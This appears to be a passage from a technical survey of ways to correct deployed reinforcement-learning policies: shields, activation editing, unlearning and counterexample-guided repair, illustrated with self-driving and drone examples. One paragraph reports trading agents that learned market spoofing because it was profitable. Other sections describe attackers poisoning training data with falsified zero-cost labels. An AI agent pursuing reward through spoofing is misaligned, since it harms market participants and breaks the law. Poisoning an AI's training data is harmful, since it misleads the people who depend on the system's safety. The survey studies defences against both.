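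As expected, the vehicle collided with obstacles when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the numbers in the shield eliminated the collisions in every configuration tested, without changing the policy. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because it had to keep the vehicle farther from obstacles. Fine-tuning or retraining the policy afterwards made little difference in most configurations, which Stolz and colleagues partly attribute to the simplicity of the task. The shield received the exact new values in these tests, whereas a real fleet would have to detect the wear and measure it.

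*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) studies the period after the environment changes but before anyone has updated the shield's model. A robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid with 16 holes, and each action normally moves it one square. After 350 attempts, the floor becomes slippery and each action moves the robot two squares. If the robot is two squares from a hole and tries to move toward it, the shield's model still predicts that it will stop just before the hole, so the shield permits the move and the robot falls in.

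The Fear Field compares the robot's predicted and actual positions after each move. If they differ by one square, it forbids every square within one square of a hole. The outdated model still predicts that the robot will stop beside the hole, but that square is now forbidden, so the shield blocks the move. The wider margin makes up for the model's error. Meanwhile, the program collects 1,000 steps of new data and retrains the model. It removes the margin once the predictions have been right for 800 steps.

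| Method | Rate of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.772% |
| Shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with Fear Field | 0.00179% |

With the Fear Field, the robot entered unsafe states about a ninth as often as with the shield alone, and in 60% of the trials it never fell into a hole. Most of the improvement over having no protection still came from the ordinary shield, partly because it prevented falls while the agent was first learning. The agents kept learning throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well a frozen policy would work with the wider margins. Even the learning agents took longer to find a new route. In 2 of the 50 trials, the robot kept entering unsafe states after the floor returned to normal and never collected the data needed to fix the model.

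The margin widens only after a wrong prediction, so the first move on a slippery floor is unprotected. This may be acceptable if most surprises happen far from a hole. More importantly for rule changes, the Fear Field, like the novelty detectors, would not react to a new law, because the law causes no prediction errors.

Other shields try to correct the model itself during use. The one in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers properties of the surroundings that it can't observe directly, and accounts for uncertainty in its predictions when it filters actions. It reduced violations in simulation, but it needs earlier data to learn how the dynamics can vary. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the shield's assumptions about the surroundings as explicit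 formulas. When the surroundings violate an assumption, a program repairs the formulas and builds a new shield from them.

### When the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions

A shield doesn't teach a frozen policy anything, so a driving policy that passes buses when it's unsafe will keep trying to pass them. A shield can therefore intervene far more often than it prevents an accident. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework*, a network that balanced a pendulum failed in 60 of 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented these failures with 65 interventions. A network that drove a line of eight cars failed 40 times, but its shield intervened 1,080 times because, after each correction, the network chose another unsafe action at the next step until the shield had moved the cars into a situation the network could handle.

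Lv and colleagues counted between 241 and 1,354 shield interventions in 200 runs of two simulated tasks, and the number rose as they added obstacles. They argue that shields suit temporary obstacles and that permanent ones justify a one-time repair, which took less total time in their comparison. Most new laws are meant to be permanent, which counts against relying on a shield indefinitely. But a high number of interventions isn't necessarily a problem. If the law requires cars to wait behind buses, a shield that makes a car wait 1,000 times is working as intended. The number matters more if each check is slow or if the replacement action leaves the agent in a situation its policy can't handle.

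*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) contains an example of each outcome, from tests of drones flying through narrow mazes. One policy hit the outer wall at the first turn, but completed the route when the researchers added a safety layer without changing the policy's weights. In another test, adding the layer only at deployment made the drone stop before finishing the route, though it broke no constraint.

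Training the policy with the shield switched on can reduce such clashes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) warns that a policy may keep attempting unsafe actions if it was trained without the filter (another name for a shield). The paper proves that training and deploying a policy with the same filter can eventually match the performance of training that accounts for the safety constraints. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a policy trained with a filter learned to avoid actions that the filter would needlessly override. After a rule change, however, this approach requires retraining the policy, which gives up the advantage of leaving it unchanged.

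Training with a shield, or safety filter, can also make the policy dependent on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots with a standard method while a filter corrected their actions. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had turned many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action. A robot that proposed driving into a wall at full speed received the reward for stopping gently, so training did not discourage the unsafe proposal. Gadipudi and colleagues solved this by training on the actions that the filter allowed, and on the actions it returned in artificial near-collision states. The resulting policies, using only local sensors and no filter, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes.

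A policy that engineers froze before adding the shield doesn't become dependent in this way. If the shield fails or someone leaves it out of a software update, the car goes back to its old way of passing buses, which is still unlawful, so the shield has to work for as long as the rule applies. If engineers keep training the policy, a shield can also hide the loss of earlier safe behaviour.

### Writing a rule after each accident

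Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, so in *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) add rules to a shield after accidents. They tested this in a driving simulator with six kinds of task, including merging, turning left and making a U-turn. After each crash, training paused and an expert received a video and a record of the car's movements. The expert worked out which action had caused the crash, then wrote rules to block that action and all similar mistakes.

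For example, a car that hits the vehicle in front may have accelerated when it was already too close. The resulting rule forbids the car from accelerating when it couldn't avoid hitting the vehicle ahead in its lane if that vehicle braked immediately. An earlier method stored only the exact state and action that led to each crash. This was useless in the driving tasks because the car almost never returned to the same state.

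Each of the five training runs needed between 24 and 26 rules, and 28 different rules covered all five. The expert wrote most of them during the first 40,000 steps, after which new kinds of crash became rare. The collision rate quickly fell to almost zero. In one crash, two other cars collided at a junction, which pushed one of them into the agent's path. Mobileye's published safety rules for self-driving cars didn't cover this, which supports the case for learning from accidents as well as planning ahead.

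When ten agents shared their rules, they had almost ten times fewer collisions in total than when each kept its rules to itself. Sharing is useful for a fleet because one car's accident can lead to a correction for every car. The rules are also separate from the policy, so engineers could add them after the policy has been trained.

The promise that no mistake will happen twice depends on whoever writes the rules. Shperberg and colleagues assume a source that can identify the action responsible for each accident and write rules that block it without blocking any safe action. In their experiments, this source was one of the paper's authors. They acknowledge that human experts may sometimes block safe actions, but consider this tolerable if it has little effect on the reward. A company would need investigators who can reliably identify the responsible action and write such rules from real crash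 data, where the cause may be disputed.

Even correct rules can forbid every action available to the car. One rule may forbid braking because a vehicle is close behind, while others forbid keeping the same speed or changing lanes. An accident is then unavoidable, but a light bump from behind is better than a head-on crash. In the experiments, the shield chose an unsafe action at random in such cases. Shperberg and colleagues suggest ranking the possible outcomes by harm, but leave this to future work.

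The method also cannot prevent a kind of accident until one has happened. This is an improvement on the rule-learning game agents described earlier, which could need ten deaths to learn a rule, but even one accident is unacceptable when pedestrians are at risk. Engineers can reduce the problem by searching for crashes in a simulator and having experts study them.

*LiSA* (2026) applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses inputs to an AI system. It turns users' reports of mistakes into reusable rules without retraining the guardrail. Because reports can be wrong, it applies a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it, and uses narrower rules where similar cases have different labels. A rule-based shield could take the same precaution when its experts disagree.

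### Editing the network's activations

A shield replaces the action the network outputs. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earlier, while the network is still computing the action. It changes the network's activations, the temporary numbers that pass from one layer to the next, without changing its weights. The paper tests this on a policy that flies groups of small drones around obstacles. At one point in this network, 30 numbers represent a drone's own motion, its neighbours and the nearby obstacles.

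A small classifier reads these numbers at every step. Das and colleagues trained it on simulated flights, labelling an activation unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps, and it was about 98% accurate. The network runs as usual while the classifier's output is "safe". After three "unsafe" outputs in a row, a second small network, the editor, starts replacing the numbers that represent neighbours and obstacles.

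Das and colleagues trained the editor only on flights that ended in a collision, so it predicts the activations ten steps further toward a crash. Putting this prediction into the policy makes it react as if the obstacle were closer than it is. The policy can already avoid nearby obstacles, so the drone turns away sooner.

They tested the method on 2,600 simulated layouts in which the original policy had at least one collision among its eight drones. The table also shows some other edits they tried.

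| Edit to unsafe activations | Total collisions | Flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
| Predicted activations, neighbours and obstacles only | 583 | 2,175 |
| Predicted activations, including the drone's own motion | 67,951 | 128 |
| Most similar activations from recorded crashes | 2,678 | 1,307 |
| Adjusting separate features linked to danger | 2,896 | 1,320 |

The best edit cut collisions by 90% and had a repair rate of 84%. The settings seem to come from comparisons on the same 2,600 layouts, so performance on new layouts might be somewhat worse. The test also doesn't measure the retention rate, because it excluded every layout that the original policy had flown safely. Das and colleagues report that the editor rarely activates on those layouts and leaves performance effectively unchanged.

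The share of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose only from 58% to 64%. The remaining 583 collisions involved less than 6% of all drones, even if each collision involved two. So about 30% of the drones avoided collisions but didn't reach their goals.

The other edits show how easily this kind of correction can fail. Changing the numbers that represent the drone's own motion caused twelve times as many collisions as making no edit, probably because the policy could no longer control the drone properly. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 caused 60,547 collisions. A shield with a correct model would have blocked the resulting actions, but activation editing has no such check and doesn't guarantee safety.

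Das and colleagues also tried the method on real, palm-sized Crazyflie drones. The classifier and editor together have fewer than 10,000 parameters and add less than a millisecond to each step, so they run on the drone's own processor. In one test, four drones crossed a room from opposite sides. One hit an obstacle under the original policy, and none did with the editor. When the drones approached from all four sides, three crashed under the original policy and none with the editor. These flights show that a method trained only in simulation can work on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate a collision rate. The drones also received the obstacles' positions in advance, so the flights didn't test whether they could detect new ones.

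Activation editing seems best suited to strengthening a response that the policy already has. For example, a driving policy trained before a law required cars to wait behind buses has learned to avoid hitting buses, but not to wait behind them. Editing its activations to make the bus seem closer might only make the car pass with more room.

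## Unlearning: removing the influence of past experience

Unlearning changes the policy itself, whereas a shield leaves the policy as it was trained. Engineers select part of the agent's past experience, called the forget set, and adjust the policy's parameters so that this experience no longer influences what the agent does. The rest of the data form the keep set, whose influence is meant to remain.

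Most research on unlearning is motivated by privacy. Under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, but a model already trained on those data may still reveal them. Some researchers also recommend unlearning for safety. The conference slides for *Reinforcement Unlearning* mention driving and robotics, where outdated or incorrect knowledge could make an agent unsafe. The idea is attractive because if a car learned a bad habit from certain recordings, removing their influence ought to remove the habit.

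### What an agent can forget

| What the agent should forget | Example | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| A user's data | One passenger's trips | The policy is statistically the same as if the passenger had never used the service |
| An environment | The inside of one house | The agent does badly there and as well as before elsewhere |
| Trajectories | Recorded runs with false labels | A test no longer recognises the runs as training data |
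| An observation | The reading of a faulty sensor | The agent chooses the same actions as one retrained without the sensor |
| A behaviour | Grasping the red cup when asked for the blue one | The robot stops doing this and can still do its other tasks |

These standards can contradict each other. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, researchers trained an agent to reach a target in a set of grid worlds, then retrained it from scratch with one world left out. The retrained agent did nearly as well in the missing world as the original had, because it had learned in the other worlds to avoid obstacles and head for the target. This is a perfect result by the standard for a user's data, since the agent never saw the world it was meant to forget. The researchers count it as a failure, because they define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it.

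Their reason is that efficient behaviour reveals the surroundings. A robot that goes straight to the kitchen shows where the kitchen is. A program observing the agent could reconstruct 50% of a small grid world before unlearning and only 20% afterwards. Performing badly is a sensible goal for a robot that has to keep a floor plan secret, but several methods proposed for safety have inherited this goal, even though it is a strange one for a car.

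### Training an agent to do worse

The simpler method in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, called decremental reinforcement learning, has two steps. The agent first wanders at random through the environment it should forget, recording what happens. Engineers then fine-tune it to minimise this loss:

L = E_forget[‖Q′(s)‖] + E_keep[‖Q′(s) − Q(s)‖]

Q and Q′ are the action values before and after unlearning, and the bars denote the largest entry in each state. Minimising the loss lowers the values in the forgotten environment and keeps them steady elsewhere.

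The formula doesn't specify which action the agent should choose instead. Behind the stopped bus, the car values passing at 10 and waiting at 8. Taken literally, the loss lowers whichever value is largest, so the value of passing would fall from 10 to 8, and then both values would fall together. The car would then choose almost arbitrarily between passing and waiting, even though the new law requires it to wait.

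In one grid world, the agent needed an average of 19 steps to reach the target before unlearning and 56 afterwards, while its performance in the other worlds changed little. Unlearning took 19 seconds, compared with 199 for retraining.

The second method, environment poisoning, changes the environment instead of lowering the values directly. In a simulator, engineers add fake obstacles or move the target, and the agent trains in the altered version. A second learning algorithm chooses the alterations, and its reward is

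R = λ₁ · (change in the agent's policy in the forgotten environment) + λ₂ · (the agent's reward elsewhere)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between misleading the agent in one place and preserving its performance in others. This took slightly longer than the decremental method but did less damage elsewhere. In a film recommender, it reduced the accuracy of recommendations for one deleted user from 92.1% to 64.4%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at about 91.5%.

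Collisions tripled in the aircraft-landing test, which used both methods. The researchers attribute the collisions to the agent forgetting critical features of its environment, and urge extreme caution in safety-critical uses. The increase is to be expected from their definition of success, which treats an agent that lands badly as having forgotten the runway, since bad landings include collisions.

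### Forgetting recorded runs

Many agents learn from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions themselves, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. Gong, Li and colleagues, in *TRAJDELETER*, describe a method for removing the influence of chosen trajectories from such an agent. Its forgetting phase trains the new policy π′ to maximise

E_keep[Q′(s, π′(s))] − λ · E_forget[Q′(s, π′(s))]

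so the policy seeks high value in the states of the keep set and low value in those of the forget set. A second phase, convergence training, then brings the new action values on the keep set back towards the old ones. Without it, a simulated one-legged robot earned about 1,300 less per run, a large loss for a robot that normally earned about 3,400. The two phases together took 10,000 training steps, compared with a million for retraining, or about 1.5% of the time.

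The method unlearned an average of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories, according to the paper's abstract. The figures for the three simulated robots were 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5%. Fine-tuning on the keep set alone did much worse, leaving between 44% and 74% of the targeted trajectories recognisable.

These percentages depend on how the test defines forgetting. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of the original agent on all the data, then compared the copies' value estimates along each trajectory with those of the unlearned agent. A trajectory counted as forgotten if the estimates differed enough. But the test identified only about 80% of the trajectories that were in an agent's training data, so about a fifth would count as forgotten even without unlearning. The test also relies on value estimates, which the unlearning method changes directly. For most of the learning algorithms,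 the test identified none of the trajectories meant to be forgotten after unlearning, although it sometimes wrongly identified a few in agents that had never been trained on them. The unlearned agents may therefore differ more from the original than retrained agents would.

A separate experiment measured behaviour, so it is better evidence that unlearning can correct an agent. The researchers corrupted the recorded actions in up to 5% of the data, which cut the one-legged robot's average return from 3,357 to 2,114. Unlearning the corrupted runs restored it to 3,360.

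### Forgetting an observation

Sometimes one of the agent's inputs is at fault. *Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes how to remove an input from an agent that stores its action values in a table. Suppose a car has a rain sensor that engineers no longer trust. The sensor's default reading is "dry". In the table, the action "keep driving" has a value of 8 when the sensor reads "dry" and 3 when it reads "wet".

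The first step, Q-Cover, overwrites the value for the changed reading with the value for the default one:

Q(other inputs, wet, a) := Q(other inputs, dry, a)

Driving on is now worth 8 whatever the sensor reads. But the old 3 also influenced the values of earlier actions that led to this state. Backward substitution therefore goes back along each recorded trajectory and recomputes them:

Q(o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) := r_{t−1} + γ Q(o_t, a_t)

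Here o is the full observation. If the earlier action earned a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, its value rises from 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. A final pass uses the new values to pick the best action in each situation.

Unlearning succeeds here to the extent that the resulting policy agrees with one retrained without the input. In a short corridor and a three-by-three grid, the two policies agreed on every action. In CliffWalking, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, they agreed on an average of 85.76% of actions across ten trained policies. The average doesn't show whether the remaining 14% were harmless detours or steps towards the edge. Removing an input can also make an agent less safe. If the rain sensor in the example was working after all, the car now drives on wet roads as if they were dry.

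### Falsified safety records

Jiang and colleagues designed Safe-RULE for agents that track costs separately from rewards. In their experiments, an attacker adds dangerous trajectories to the training data and labels them with zero cost and a high reward. An agent that learns from these data underestimates how dangerous the recorded actions are. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% or 15% of the data.

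The agents typically have two critics, which estimate future reward Q_r and future cost Q_c, and an actor, which is the policy itself. On the keep set, the critics train as usual. On the forget set, Safe-RULE instead gives them these losses:

reward critic: softplus(Q_r(s,a) − Q̄_r)

cost critic: softplus(κ + σ − Q_c(s,a))

The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. Q̄_r is a modest reference value taken from the clean data, κ is the cost limit and σ is a small margin. With κ = 10 and σ = 0.5, a falsified action with an estimated cost of 2 adds 8.5 to the loss, while one with an estimated cost of 15 adds only 0.01. Training therefore raises the estimated cost until it is safely above the limit, then changes it little.

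The actor has one loss for each set:

keep: −1[Q_c ≤ κ] · Q_r + softplus(Q_c − κ)

forget: 1[Q_c ≥ κ] · Q_r + softplus(κ + σ − Q_c)

The critics here rate the action the policy currently chooses, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The keep loss favours high reward within the cost limit. The forget loss reverses this and is scaled by an adjustable weight β.

Jiang and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks with three kinds of attack. These examples come from the attack that inserted the most costly trajectories:

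| Algorithm and task | Poisoned data | Cost before | Cost after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag, reaching a goal | 5% | 208.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| BCQ-Lag, driving in a circle | 15% | 136.2 | 34.4 | 331.0 | 365.4 |
| BCQ-Lag, running under a speed limit | 15% | 74.2 | 10.1 | 2,898 | 1,801 |
| COptiDICE, driving in a circle | 5% | 94.1 | 38.3 | 190.9 | 175.0 |
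| CPQ, running under a speed limit | 5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −3,000 | 933 |

The improvements are often large. In the last row, the poisoned agent stayed within the limit but could not do its task, and unlearning made it useful again. But in 31 of the 96 combinations of algorithm, task, attack and amount of poison, the cost was still above the limit of 10 after unlearning. Reward fell in 35 of the 96. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a robot that has been speeding earns less when it slows down.

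Unlearning took 5 to 10 minutes with one of the algorithms, about 3% to 4% of the time needed for retraining. It is less clear which parts of the method matter. Jiang and colleagues argue that the actor will return to its corrupted behaviour unless the critics also unlearn. But when they did not apply unlearning to the critics in 16 of the settings, the final cost was lower in 8 and higher in 7.

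### Robot and language models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Such a robot might be asked for the blue cup and pick up the red one. The fault could be in how the model processes the image of the cups, in how it connects the word "blue" to the image, or in a learned tendency to reach for a particular place. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) therefore edits the three corresponding parts of the model in turn.

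Besides a forget set and a keep set, they use a boundary set of similar scenes in which the behaviour should stay the same. For a car that has to stop passing buses, this set would contain delivery trucks. To choose which layers of the language part to edit, they compute a ratio for each layer l:

Sig(l) = ‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / ‖gradient of the keep loss‖

A gradient measures how strongly a loss responds to small changes in the layer's parameters. A layer with gradients of 6 and 2 scores 3, and one with gradients of 6 and 12 scores 0.5. Editing the layer that scores 3 should remove as much unwanted behaviour with less damage to the rest. Training then minimises

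L_keep + λ₁L_features − λ₂L_forget − λ₃L_mismatch

L_keep penalises errors and changes on the keep set, and L_features penalises changes in how the model represents the kept and boundary scenes. Because of the minus signs, training increases the model's error on the forget set and moves its responses there away from the original ones.

On recordings from real robots, the edited model completed 78% of tasks and committed safety violations in 5% of tests. Plain gradient ascent, which only increases the error on the forget set, had the same violation rate but completed 40% of tasks. Editing only the vision part led to 65% of tasks completed and violations in 12% of tests, which supports the view that the unwanted behaviour is spread across the model. The full edit was still not very selective, because accuracy on the behaviour it should have preserved fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

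Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and rounding can partly undo a small edit. After rounding to 4 bits, violations rose from 5% to 8% with VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% with gradient ascent. A corrected robot therefore needs testing after any rounding. Ranjan and Polyzou do not formally guarantee erasure, and leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

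*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) adapts a common way of training language models, in which the model attempts a task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. To make an agent forget a particular run, the method adds that run to the group with a penalised reward. This can lower the average enough that training reinforces the other attempts even though they have not improved. For example, if four ordinary attempts each score 10, none is above average and none is reinforced. Adding a run with a score of −10 lowers the average to 6, so training would reinforce all four. The method avoids this by calculating the adjustment for the run to be forgotten separately.

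### Exact unlearning and its price

None of these methods guarantees that the data have lost all their influence. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee for agents that learn from a stream of users, one episode at a time. They replace the deleted user z_t with a fixed dummy user z′ and require that

unlearn(A(z₁, …, z_t, …, z_T)) has the same distribution as A(z₁, …, z′, …, z_T)

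where A is the learning algorithm and T is the number of episodes. "Same distribution" means that every possible outcome is exactly as likely as if the dummy had been there from the start.

The agent learns from running totals, such as how often each action led to each state. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to these totals. When a user asks for deletion, the algorithm compares how likely the noisy totals are with and without that user's data. Suppose deletion lowers a count from 500 to 499, the noise has a standard deviation of 50, and the noisy total was 520. That total is 99% as likely with the new count as with the old one, so the algorithm keeps it with a probability of 99%. If the algorithm keeps every total that the user affected, the policy does not change. Otherwise, it retrains on the episodes that follow.

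To make this efficient, the algorithm stores sums over blocks of episodes in a binary tree. For example, the total for seven episodes adds the sums for a block of four, a block of two and a single episode, each with its own noise. Deleting one user affects only about log₂ T sums for T episodes, or about 20 for a million episodes.

The noise depends on a stability parameter ρ. Changing one user can alter the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. In the paper's headline result, unlearning is expected to take ρ√(ln T) times as much computation as retraining. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.01 × √13.8, or about 3.7%. The detailed theorem includes a constant that the headline result omits, and the probability of retraining there is ρ√(2 log₂ T), or about 6.3%.

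The price is that the agent learns more slowly. Regret is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that regret is at most of the order of

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ

The last term comes from the noise, and it grows as ρ shrinks. In a tiny problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, the noise term is about 12.6 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent can receive at most 1 per step, or 10 million in total, so the bound guarantees nothing here. They also prove that any algorithm with this stability must lose at least on the order of HSA/ρ in reward, which is 40,000 in this example, so the true loss could be anywhere from a trivial share of the reward to nearly all of it.

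The method also has practical limits. The proof covers only problems small enough for a table, and storage grows with the number of episodes. The company has to use the noisy algorithm from the start, so the method can't help with an ordinary policy that is already deployed. Retraining, when necessary, requires knowing how later users would have responded to different actions, which in practice probably means having a simulator.

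The stability that reduces the compute needed for exact unlearning also makes it a weak tool for safety. Deleting one episode can change the probability of any outcome by at most ρ, including the outcome that the policy passes stopped buses. If ρ is 0.01, the deletion can make this at most one percentage point less likely. Such a small change is ideal for privacy, where nobody should be able to tell whether a particular passenger used the service, but it is of little use to an engineer who wants the policy to change.

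### Did the behaviour come from the data?

The case for correcting an agent by unlearning rests on three premises: that the unsafe behaviour came from data that engineers can identify, that a policy trained without those data would not behave that way, and that unlearning produces something close to that policy. How well these premises hold depends on what went wrong.

These premises fit falsified or faulty data best. If a fleet's brake sensor gave wrong readings for two weeks in March, engineers know which recordings to remove, and the rest show correctly how the brakes work. Data poisoned by an attacker is harder to identify. Jiang and colleagues assume that someone has already separated the poisoned data from the clean data, and acknowledge that their method can't remove poison that nobody has found. When the data is separated correctly, the restored performance in Gong and colleagues'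 poisoning experiment supports the other two premises, at least for simulated robots.

A self-driving car can learn to roll through stop signs from a few bad examples in recordings of human drivers. A program can find those drives, but a car trained without them still needs enough examples of drivers who stopped. Even then, it may roll through stop signs if its reward favours saving time.

Byrd's trading agents discovered spoofing because it was profitable. Engineers could delete every episode in which such an agent spoofed, but if it continued to learn from the same reward, it would probably discover spoofing again. The responsible episodes are also hard to identify. An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data, so an early success with fake bids influences thousands of later trades, which remain if engineers delete only the first spoof.

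After a rule change, the first premise may hold while the second fails. The recordings of cars passing stopped buses are still accurate, and only the evaluation of passing has changed. A policy trained without them has to rely on similar situations, so it will probably treat a stopped bus like a delivery truck and keep passing it illegally. The agent that almost perfectly navigated a grid world missing from its training shows how easily this can happen. Engineers could remove the truck recordings as well, but then the car may no longer know how to get down a shopping street. Relabelling the bus recordings is more useful than discarding them, because the more encounters the fleet has recorded, the better it can learn where the new rule applies.

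Unlearning can't teach a car to avoid a new object, such as a mattress, because the car didn't learn to hit mattresses from any recording that could be removed.

The third premise is uncertain even when the other two hold. Yang and colleagues try to match the policy that retraining would produce, and they come close in small problems. *Reinforcement Unlearning* has a different goal, since its retrained agent failed the test for forgetting. An engineer who adopts one of these methods because retraining would be too expensive should therefore check which result the method is designed to approximate.

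### Acting well in a forgotten situation

A person who has their data deleted from a film recommender may never use it again, so it doesn't matter how bad its suggestions for them become. But a self-driving car that has learned to drive past stopped school buses will still encounter them after unlearning that behavior. It has to stop smoothly behind the bus and set off again once the law allows, which takes more skill than driving past. Unlearning methods that aim for low value in the forgotten states therefore push the car's policy in the wrong direction.

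This problem is especially clear in Safe-RULE, although its purpose is safety. Suppose the forget set contains recordings of cars passing stopped buses, falsely labelled as safe. The critics have unlearned them successfully, so passing now has an estimated cost of 12 and an estimated reward of 2. Waiting has a cost of 0 and a reward of 8. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 0.5, the actor's losses are:

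| | Passing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the state is in the keep set | 2.1 | −8.0 |
| Loss if the state is in the forget set | 2.2 | 10.5 |

Minimising the keep loss pushes the policy toward waiting, as it should. Minimising the forget loss pushes it toward passing, because passing now has a high estimated cost and a low estimated reward. Jiang and colleagues write that this part of the loss moves the actor toward actions "considered unsafe on the forget states", to shift the policy away from the poisoned data. But once the cost critic is accurate, those actions include the falsified one.

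The keep loss can outweigh the forget loss if stopped buses are common enough in the clean recordings. Suppose every forgotten recording shows a stopped bus and the forget loss has its starting weight, β = 0.1. The total loss then favours waiting if stopped buses make up more than about 8% of the clean data, and passing if they are rarer. With β = 1, the threshold rises to 82%.

Safe-RULE also adjusts β automatically, raising it while the estimated cost of the policy's actions in the forget states is below κ + σ. If the car has learned to wait, its cost there is 0, which the method treats as incomplete forgetting. The gap of 10.5, multiplied by the step size of 0.25, raises β from 0.1 to its maximum of 1 in a single update, so the method pushes hardest against the policy when the car is behaving well.

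Costs fell sharply in most of the experiments' settings, so this doesn't usually ruin the result. The critics may raise the estimated cost of every action in a forgotten state, which would give the dangerous action little advantage under the forget loss. But the tests measured only the total cost of whole runs. The natural way to settle the question would be to place the corrected agent in the forgotten states and record what it does, which the tests did not do.

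A defender could also argue that a good policy never reaches the forgotten states, which is fair for hazards that the agent can avoid. If the poisoned recordings show a robot driving through a hazard zone, a corrected robot that stays outside the zone doesn't need to act well inside it. The argument doesn't work for buses, because other people decide where they stop, or for a robot that someone pushes into the zone.

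Another option is to forget an action without forgetting the state. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* comes closer to this, because it penalises particular runs while the ordinary reward still reinforces good alternatives. VLA-Forget's forget loss is less specific, since it rises whether the robot picks up the blue cup as asked or knocks over the red one. Choosing well therefore depends on what the robot has learned from the keep and boundary sets. A boundary set that includes correct behaviour in almost the same scene would help.

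If engineers know the true cost of the forgotten actions, it is simpler to correct the false labels and apply the keep loss to all the data, including the recordings they would otherwise have tried to erase. In the bus example, this gives waiting a loss of −8.0 and passing a loss of 2.1 wherever the car meets a bus. The poisoned recordings then become useful examples of what to avoid. This is fine-tuning on relabelled data rather than unlearning, and it isn't an option if privacy law requires the data to be deleted. It also fails if the attacker altered the recorded positions as well as the labels, because engineers then can't work out what the cost should have been.

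## Repairing the policy only where it is unsafe

Fine-tuning on relabelled recordings can teach a car to wait behind a bus, but it changes parameters that the car also uses behind delivery trucks. Repair methods try to change a policy's behaviour only in the situations where it is unsafe. Engineers therefore have to work out which situations those are and keep the change from affecting others.

### Learning from counterexamples

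A counterexample is a situation where the policy has been shown to break a requirement, such as a starting point from which the car passes a stopped bus. In counterexample-guided repair, a search or verification tool finds counterexamples, and an optimiser changes the policy until it handles them. The search then runs again, because the change may have caused new failures, and the process repeats until the search finds no more. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) refined trained policies this way in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, using a statistical search to find the failures.

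On the wet road described earlier, the car has to brake 60 metres from the bus, well before it does anything unlawful. An optimiser that considered only the unlawful pass would have nothing useful to change. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, therefore use a safety critic's estimate of future cost, Q_c(s,a). In the notation used so far, each repair step amounts to

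minimise the policy's training loss subject to Q_c(s, π(s)) ≤ κ for every counterexample s

The critic may also be wrong. If it wrongly rates continuing to drive at 60 metres as harmless, the constraint is already satisfied and the policy does not change. The algorithm therefore repairs the critic and the policy together.

Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, and they give no general guarantee that the loop ends. The critic is a neural network, so it can forget old counterexamples while it learns from new ones. It might learn that it is dangerous to keep driving on a wet road, then forget this while learning about a bus on a bend. The policy then goes back to its old behaviour, the search finds the same counterexample again, and the loop never finishes.

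In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues avoid this by keeping every fault they find as a permanent constraint. Their policies are sets of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and picks the action with the highest total. To repair the policy, a program finds the smallest change in the leaf scores that makes the policy choose a different action in every faulty state.

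Suppose two trees score passing at 6 and 4, and waiting at 5 and 3. The totals are 10 and 8, so the car passes. Lowering either score for passing by slightly more than 2 makes it wait. Only one leaf per tree affects this decision, whereas in a neural network any weight might. The edit also lowers the score for passing in other states that lead to the same leaf, which helps if they contain another bus but does harm if they contain a truck.

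The repair guarantees a different action but not necessarily a safe one, though a later round can detect an unsafe replacement as a new fault. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, safe behaviour is possible from every starting state, and computing time is unlimited. In tests on 13 planning problems, the repaired policies were, with very few exceptions, unsafe from far fewer starting states than before, and they generally reached their goals at least as often. The final attempt to prove safety often ran out of time.

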